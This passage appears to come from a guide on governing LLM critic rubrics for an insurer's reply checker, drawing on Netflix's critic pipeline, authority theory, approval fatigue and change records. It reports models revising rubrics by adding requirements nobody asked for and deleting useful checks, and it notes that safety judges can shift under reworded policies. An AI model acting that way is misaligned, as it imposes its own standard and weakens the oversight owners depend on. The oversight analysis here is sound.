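The method raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions with known answers, by 6.0 to 20.4 points compared with ordinary GRPO and a fixed critic. But its lead over the best of the other training algorithms was only 0.2 to 1.8 points. Each result comes from a single run, so a lead that small could be due to chance.

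Fan and Yoon also trained a new model using the final rubric from the start. It scored 9.04 on the hard part of HealthBench, compared with 13.02 for the model trained while the rubric was changing and 10.56 for ordinary GRPO. They suggest that the order of revisions matters, because criteria that correct mistakes made late in training may not suit a model that is just starting. A rubric that comes out of a successful training run therefore isn't necessarily a better statement of what the organisation wants, and handlers should check it before the insurer uses it to judge live replies.

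## Who maintains the criteria and approves changes

When a rubric keeps changing, someone has to decide which changes take effect. Netflix's critics for recommendation explanations are the best-documented example of how a company can organise this. Kong and colleagues describe four phases: birth, training, deployment and monitoring.

In the birth phase, Netflix's writing experts define the criteria, write guidelines for the human raters and invent difficult examples. The guidelines also serve as the first version of each critic's rubric. Netflix keeps the criteria confidential, so outsiders can't assess whether they are good.

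The company had about 900 labelled explanations when its online trials began. Experts wrote some of them, a model wrote others as borderline cases, and the rest came from the real generator. About 54% were failures, a far higher share than in ordinary output. When raters fail an explanation, they write down why.

### Tuning on reasons

Netflix tunes a separate critic for each of its three compulsory criteria. Software first splits the labelled examples into training, validation and test sets, then repeats these steps up to a fixed number of times:

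1. The critic judges the training and validation examples with the current rubric and gives a label and a reason for each.
2. Software scores the rubric on the validation examples and saves it if it is the best so far. If every measure reaches its required level, tuning stops.
3. Software collects the examples that the critic labelled wrongly.
4. A second model looks at the examples that both the critic and the rater failed, and compares their reasons. Software adds the examples where the reasons differ.
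5. Another model reads the collected examples and rewrites the rubric.

The fourth step catches correct rejections made for the wrong reason. Suppose the insurer's critic fails "You're covered, and a plumber will come today" because it promises a plumber, while the claims handler failed it because it promises cover. The labels match, so tuning on labels alone would leave the rubric unchanged. The critic might then pass a reply that promises cover but doesn't mention a plumber.

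The score in the second step is

score = 3 × fail recall + pass recall + agreement on reasons

Agreement on reasons is the share of all explanations failed by raters that the critic also fails for the same reason, so each failure the critic misses lowers two of the score's three terms. With 100 bad and 100 good examples, catching one more bad explanation for the right reason adds 0.04 to the score, while passing one more good explanation adds 0.01. A new rubric could therefore wrongly reject three more good explanations for every extra bad one it caught for the right reason and still score higher than the old rubric.

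Whoever chooses these weights helps set the standard, even though the rubric doesn't include them. At the insurer, the head of claims should choose them, because they determine how many good replies the company will hold back to stop one that makes a promise.

Netflix also checked the model that compares reasons. Trained raters judged 300 pairs, and the model agreed with them 98.6% of the time. This figure isn't the critic's accuracy, because deciding whether two reasons match is much easier than judging an explanation. Kong and colleagues don't report how many pairs matched, and if nearly all did, a model that always answered "agree" would do almost as well. The critic and the comparing model are also from the same model family, so they may share some errors.

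To test whether reasons help, Kong and colleagues ran the same procedure without the fourth step, using eight splits of the data. On one criterion, tuning with reasons raised fail recall more than tuning with labels alone, but lowered pass recall. On another, the original rubric was already nearly optimal, and the two methods did equally well. On the third, every rewrite based on labels alone sharply reduced fail recall, so the software kept roughly the original rubric, while tuning with reasons improved all three measures. Reasons therefore seem worth collecting when the first rubric is weak. However, the eight splits reuse the same examples, and Kong and colleagues didn't compare their method with other tools for rewriting prompts.

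### The gate and the viewing test

During deployment, the tuned critics screen every explanation, with up to three retries. The generator writes explanations for each title rather than for each member, so one bad explanation can reach many members.

Kong and colleagues treat a lasting fall in the pass rate of first drafts as a sign that the generator has got worse. A stricter critic would also lower the pass rate, so a team needs something like an anchor set to tell whether the generator or the critic has changed.

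Netflix then tested the explanations on its mobile app for five weeks, with tens of millions of members. Members who saw explanations shifted their viewing towards titles they hadn't watched before, by a relative 0.2% compared with members who saw none. Sessions in which a member found something to play rose by 0.3%. Both differences were statistically significant. No member escalated a complaint about an explanation's quality.

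These results suggest that the explanations are useful, but viewing behaviour doesn't show that the critics matched the experts' intent, since a misleading explanation can also persuade someone to press play. The test also doesn't isolate the critics' contribution, because one group saw explanations that had passed the critics and the other saw none. Netflix could measure that contribution by also showing some members explanations screened only by the original rubrics, and having its writing experts grade both kinds. The insurer has even more reason to be careful about relying on customers' reactions, since the replies that please customers most may be the ones that promise cover.

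### When a critic goes back for tuning

Monitoring relies on about 300 newly rated explanations a week during tests. Netflix samples from those that passed at once, those that passed after revision and those that the software dropped, with extra weight on new titles. At least three raters label each explanation, and the majority label becomes the reference. Software then scores the critic and each rater against the majority, and raises an alert unless

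critic's score ≥ raters' average score − 2 × standard deviation of raters' scores

It applies this test to fail recall, pass recall and agreement on reasons, first for the whole sample and then for new titles alone. If three raters have fail recalls of 0.92, 0.90 and 0.88, the standard deviation is 0.02 and the critic's fail recall must be at least 0.86. If the raters have 0.95, 0.85 and 0.75, the standard deviation is 0.10 and the critic needs only 0.65.

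The moving threshold avoids penalising the critic for a batch that people also find hard. But it is loosest when raters disagree most, which may be when a guideline has become unclear. An insurer using this test should therefore review a criterion whenever its handlers start to disagree about it, even if the critic raises no alert.

An alert sends the critic back for tuning on the enlarged set of examples. A person must review the new rubric before it goes live, and Netflix keeps the previous one so that it can roll back. No alert occurred during the five-week test, so the critics evidently stayed close to the raters for that long. But there is no record of retuning after an alert in live use, much like govllm's automatic quarantine. Nobody yet knows whether retuning would produce a better rubric, or whether the reviewer would reject a worse one.

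So far, reading the weekly sample has led to more changes than the alert has. Reviewers found explanations whose acceptability depended on how confident they sounded. They also found comparisons between stand-up specials that had the same tags but came from very different cultural settings. Such cases may barely affect the agreement figures. When a pattern recurs, the experts revise the guidelines that raters follow, and Netflix retunes the critics to match. Labels made under the old guidelines may then be wrong, and Kong and colleagues don't describe rechecking them.

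### Who has set the standard?

Netflix's experts write the guidelines, a model rewrites the rubrics, and a person approves the result. If the insurer works the same way, the head of claims will approve rubrics worded by a model, and it isn't obvious whose standard they will reflect.

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, offer a useful distinction. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over the decision. In their economic model, a boss can always overrule a subordinate, but does so only when well enough informed to know a better option. A boss who hasn't looked into the matter approves the proposal, and is right to, because an uninformed choice could easily be worse. If the boss is informed with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, the subordinate has real authority with probability

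(1 − E) × e

If a model proposes every rubric revision and the head of claims properly investigates one in ten, the model's draft determines the other 90%, even though the head has signed all of them.

How much the loss of control matters depends on what Aghion and Tirole call congruence, the average share of the boss's best possible gain that the subordinate's preferred option delivers. If the model nearly always proposes what the head of claims would have chosen, losing control does little harm. The theory is about people with their own interests, but a model's proposals can differ from the owner's wishes whether or not the model has interests.

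Asgari and colleagues asked models to review the checks for their cloud-security reports and fix any gaps or ambiguities, and found large differences in the results. Claude Opus 5.5 started from checks written by a person, which passed 97% of correct reports. After the model revised them four times, the checks passed 6% of correct reports in one run and 11% in another. It had mostly added requirements that weren't part of the task, such as advice on how to fix each problem.

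The model also revised a second rubric, which contained a check, learned from labelled reports, that failed any report omitting a real weakness. The model deleted this check almost everywhere, once describing it as vague. The share of unforeseen omissions that the rubric caught fell from 100% to 25% in one run and to 8% in the other. No person's standard had changed, so this wasn't criteria drift.

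Two other Claude models caused similar damage, as did Opus on two public datasets with human labels. On one dataset, learning from labels had raised the share of faithful answers that passed from 43% to 71%, and one round of self-review lowered it to 46%. All the revising models came from one company, and only 12 reports contained an unforeseen omission, but the main effects are far too large to be due to chance.

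Someone who approved each of these revisions as a minor edit would have been responsible for a standard that a model had written. By signing the rubric, the head of claims becomes accountable for all of it, but controls only the changes whose effects are visible before signing.

### The case for delegation

Models can still do much of the drafting. In *DoGBench* (2026), a test of AI-written software documentation, rubrics written by models covered 90.9% of the 242 criteria that project maintainers had confirmed. The maintainers' rubrics covered 59.8% of the models' criteria. Many of the criteria the maintainers left out were routine checks that reviewers tend to leave unstated, and experts who later read the models' rubrics often agreed with points they hadn't thought of.

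*Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that developers didn't need to completely rewrite any model-drafted rubric, but they removed unnecessary requirements from 31 rubrics and false statements, such as a wrong diagnosis of the bug, from nine. Unnecessary requirements also ruined the security rubrics, so a reviewer should look for them first. *Rubricon* (2026) presents an automatic method for writing rubrics but still recommends that experts always review the results, arguing that this takes far less time than writing a rubric from scratch.

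Letting a model change the criteria works badly when it does so without reference to people's verdicts. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), having a model expand and rephrase human-written criteria lowered agreement between critics and people by 15% to 20%. Han and Kim's rewrites, also made without human labels, did not detectably improve agreement with people.

Asgari and colleagues compared the two approaches, starting from a rubric that passed only 5.6% of correct reports. In one approach, the model wrote its own test reports and revised the rubric whenever a critic's verdict differed from the one the model intended. The critic gave the intended verdict on at least 71 of 72 tests in every round, but the rubric still passed only 5.6% of real correct reports. In the other, the model revised the rubric once after seeing 36 labelled reports, which raised the pass rate to more than 80%. The insurer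 can therefore let a model propose wording, as long as handlers supply the verdicts that the wording has to reproduce.

The head of claims can also delegate to people. Aghion and Tirole argue that subordinates put more effort into finding good options when nobody can overrule them. Senior handlers could have the final say on criteria for tone and brevity, where a mistake does little harm, while the head still decides what counts as a promise. The head would then have fewer revisions to study and could study them properly.

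### The risk of routine approval

Approval can turn into a habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests for permission to run a command. Most commands are safe, so that rate alone doesn't show that users approve out of habit. Anthropic therefore had a research firm test 1,053 paid professionals by replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

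An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was promoting that check. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and people with more at stake might do better. But the decline over a session could plausibly also affect anyone who approves small rubric edits all day.

Users of the same product rejected 39% of the plans it proposed. Perhaps people think harder about a whole proposal than about one request in a long series, though a plan also contains more to object to. The insurer could collect minor edits into one monthly proposal, provided that it lists the edits with the largest effects first. Otherwise reviewers could miss a harmful edit among twenty harmless ones.

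Seeing a model's answer first may also sway reviewers. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 people labelled the themes of community conversations, some of them with suggestions from a model. The suggestions didn't make people faster but did make them more confident, and people adopted so many that the mix of labels changed. The model's score rose when the researchers graded it against those labels.

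The models are old, and the task often had several reasonable answers. Borderline replies at the insurer also often have several reasonable verdicts, so handlers should judge the replies that a revision affects before they see either the old or the new verdict.

### What a reviewer needs to see

With a weaker critic, a reviewer who compares only the old and new wording could correctly conclude that they mean the same and still approve a change in the verdicts. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, had four inexpensive critics decide whether AI agents had broken a safety policy. They then reworded the policy, and three people certified that its meaning hadn't changed. Some rewordings still changed more verdicts than rerunning the critic with the original text did, by up to 9.1 percentage points. Moving the exceptions to the front had the largest effect on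 three of the four critics. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model, rewording changed no more verdicts than rerunning did.

The reviewer therefore needs to see which verdicts changed. Suppose the insurer tests a new definition of a promise on 1,000 labelled replies. Handlers marked 100 of them as failing. With the old rubric, the critic caught 90 of those, and the new definition changes 34 verdicts.

| Change in the critic's verdict | Replies handlers passed | Replies handlers failed |
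|---|---|---|
| From pass to fail | 14 | 6 |
| From fail to pass | 9 | 5 |

The new rubric raises fail recall from 90% to 91%, but it also passes five promises that the old one caught. The reviewer should read those five first and check whether they have something in common. If all five concern theft claims, the revision has lowered the standard for one group of customers, and the overall figures would not show it.

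The critic's reasons should appear beside its verdicts, because a revision can change the reason for a rejection without changing the verdict. The reviewer should therefore also read a sample of rejections whose verdict stayed the same.

Asgari and colleagues propose a way to show what each check contributes to a rubric that rejects any output failing even one check. If an output fails k checks, each of those checks gets a share of 1/k. A check's credit is the sum of its shares on bad outputs, and its blame is the sum of its shares on good outputs. A check has a "unique catch" when it is the only one that a bad output fails, so deleting the check would let that output through.

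In the experiments on security reports, the revising models deleted 186 checks. Of these, 78 had caught a problem that no other check caught, and only two had been blamed for any error, so the models were deleting many useful checks.

Asgari and colleagues then tested rules for accepting or blocking each change automatically. The most reliable combination blocked the deletion of any check that caught a problem the others missed, and blocked any new check that failed a good report. It also froze every check that had come from a person or from labels. With these rules, nine of the ten series of revisions stayed within five points of their starting quality. In the tenth, the software misclassified a rewritten check as new and accepted it.

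The freeze matters because a useful check can have no credit. If the insurer's labelled replies include no promises about theft, a check for such promises will appear worthless, and only a record of who asked for it and why will keep it from being removed. Even a careful test has limits. Ding, Pang and colleagues found in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026) that rubric edits can pass a benchmark and still shift verdicts on other kinds of output.

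### A maintenance record for the insurer's critic

Insurers already have a pattern to follow in the rules for changing the models that some of them use to calculate how much capital they must hold. According to EIOPA's *Policy for changing the full and partial internal models*, EU law requires these insurers to have an approved policy that separates minor changes from major ones, and to get their supervisor's approval before making a major change. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's 2018 guidance asked insurers applying for a major change to provide a justification, a description and log of changes, evidence of independent validation and the board's approval. Several minor changes could also together count as a major one.

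These rules don't apply to critics, but the point about minor changes does. Twelve edits that each change 0.5% of verdicts could together change 6%. The insurer should therefore compare every new version with both the previous version and the last one that received a full review.

The record for the ban on promising cover might look like this:

| Entry | What the insurer records |
|---|---|
| Owner | The head of claims decides what counts as a promise. A named engineer looks after the prompt, the model and the software. |
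| Version | Rubric 3.2, with its date, the exact model and prompt, the rejection threshold, and who or what drafted each change and why |
| Reference set | 140 bad and 1,800 good replies, with handlers' verdicts and reasons, the rubric version they used, and a separate anchor set |
| Triggers for review | A new model or prompt, an anchor alarm, a fall in either recall, growing disagreement among handlers, new policy wording, a new version of the assistant, a recurring complaint, or six months without a review |
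| Approval | A senior handler may approve rewording that changes no verdict on the reference set. The head of claims approves everything else, after reading the changed verdicts and reasons. Nobody approves their own draft. |
| Rollback | Rubric 3.1, stored with its model, prompt and threshold. The manager on duty can restore it at once and tell the head of claims afterwards. |

The insurer should allow a quick rollback without prior approval, because more promises could go out while staff wait for a meeting. But restoring the old text brings back the old verdicts only if the provider still offers the old model. If that model is no longer available, the insurer should send every draft about cover to a claims handler until it has tested a replacement.

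A rollback also doesn't correct replies that customers have already received. If the software logs the rubric version with every verdict, handlers can find the replies that the faulty version passed, check them for promises and write to the customers who received one.
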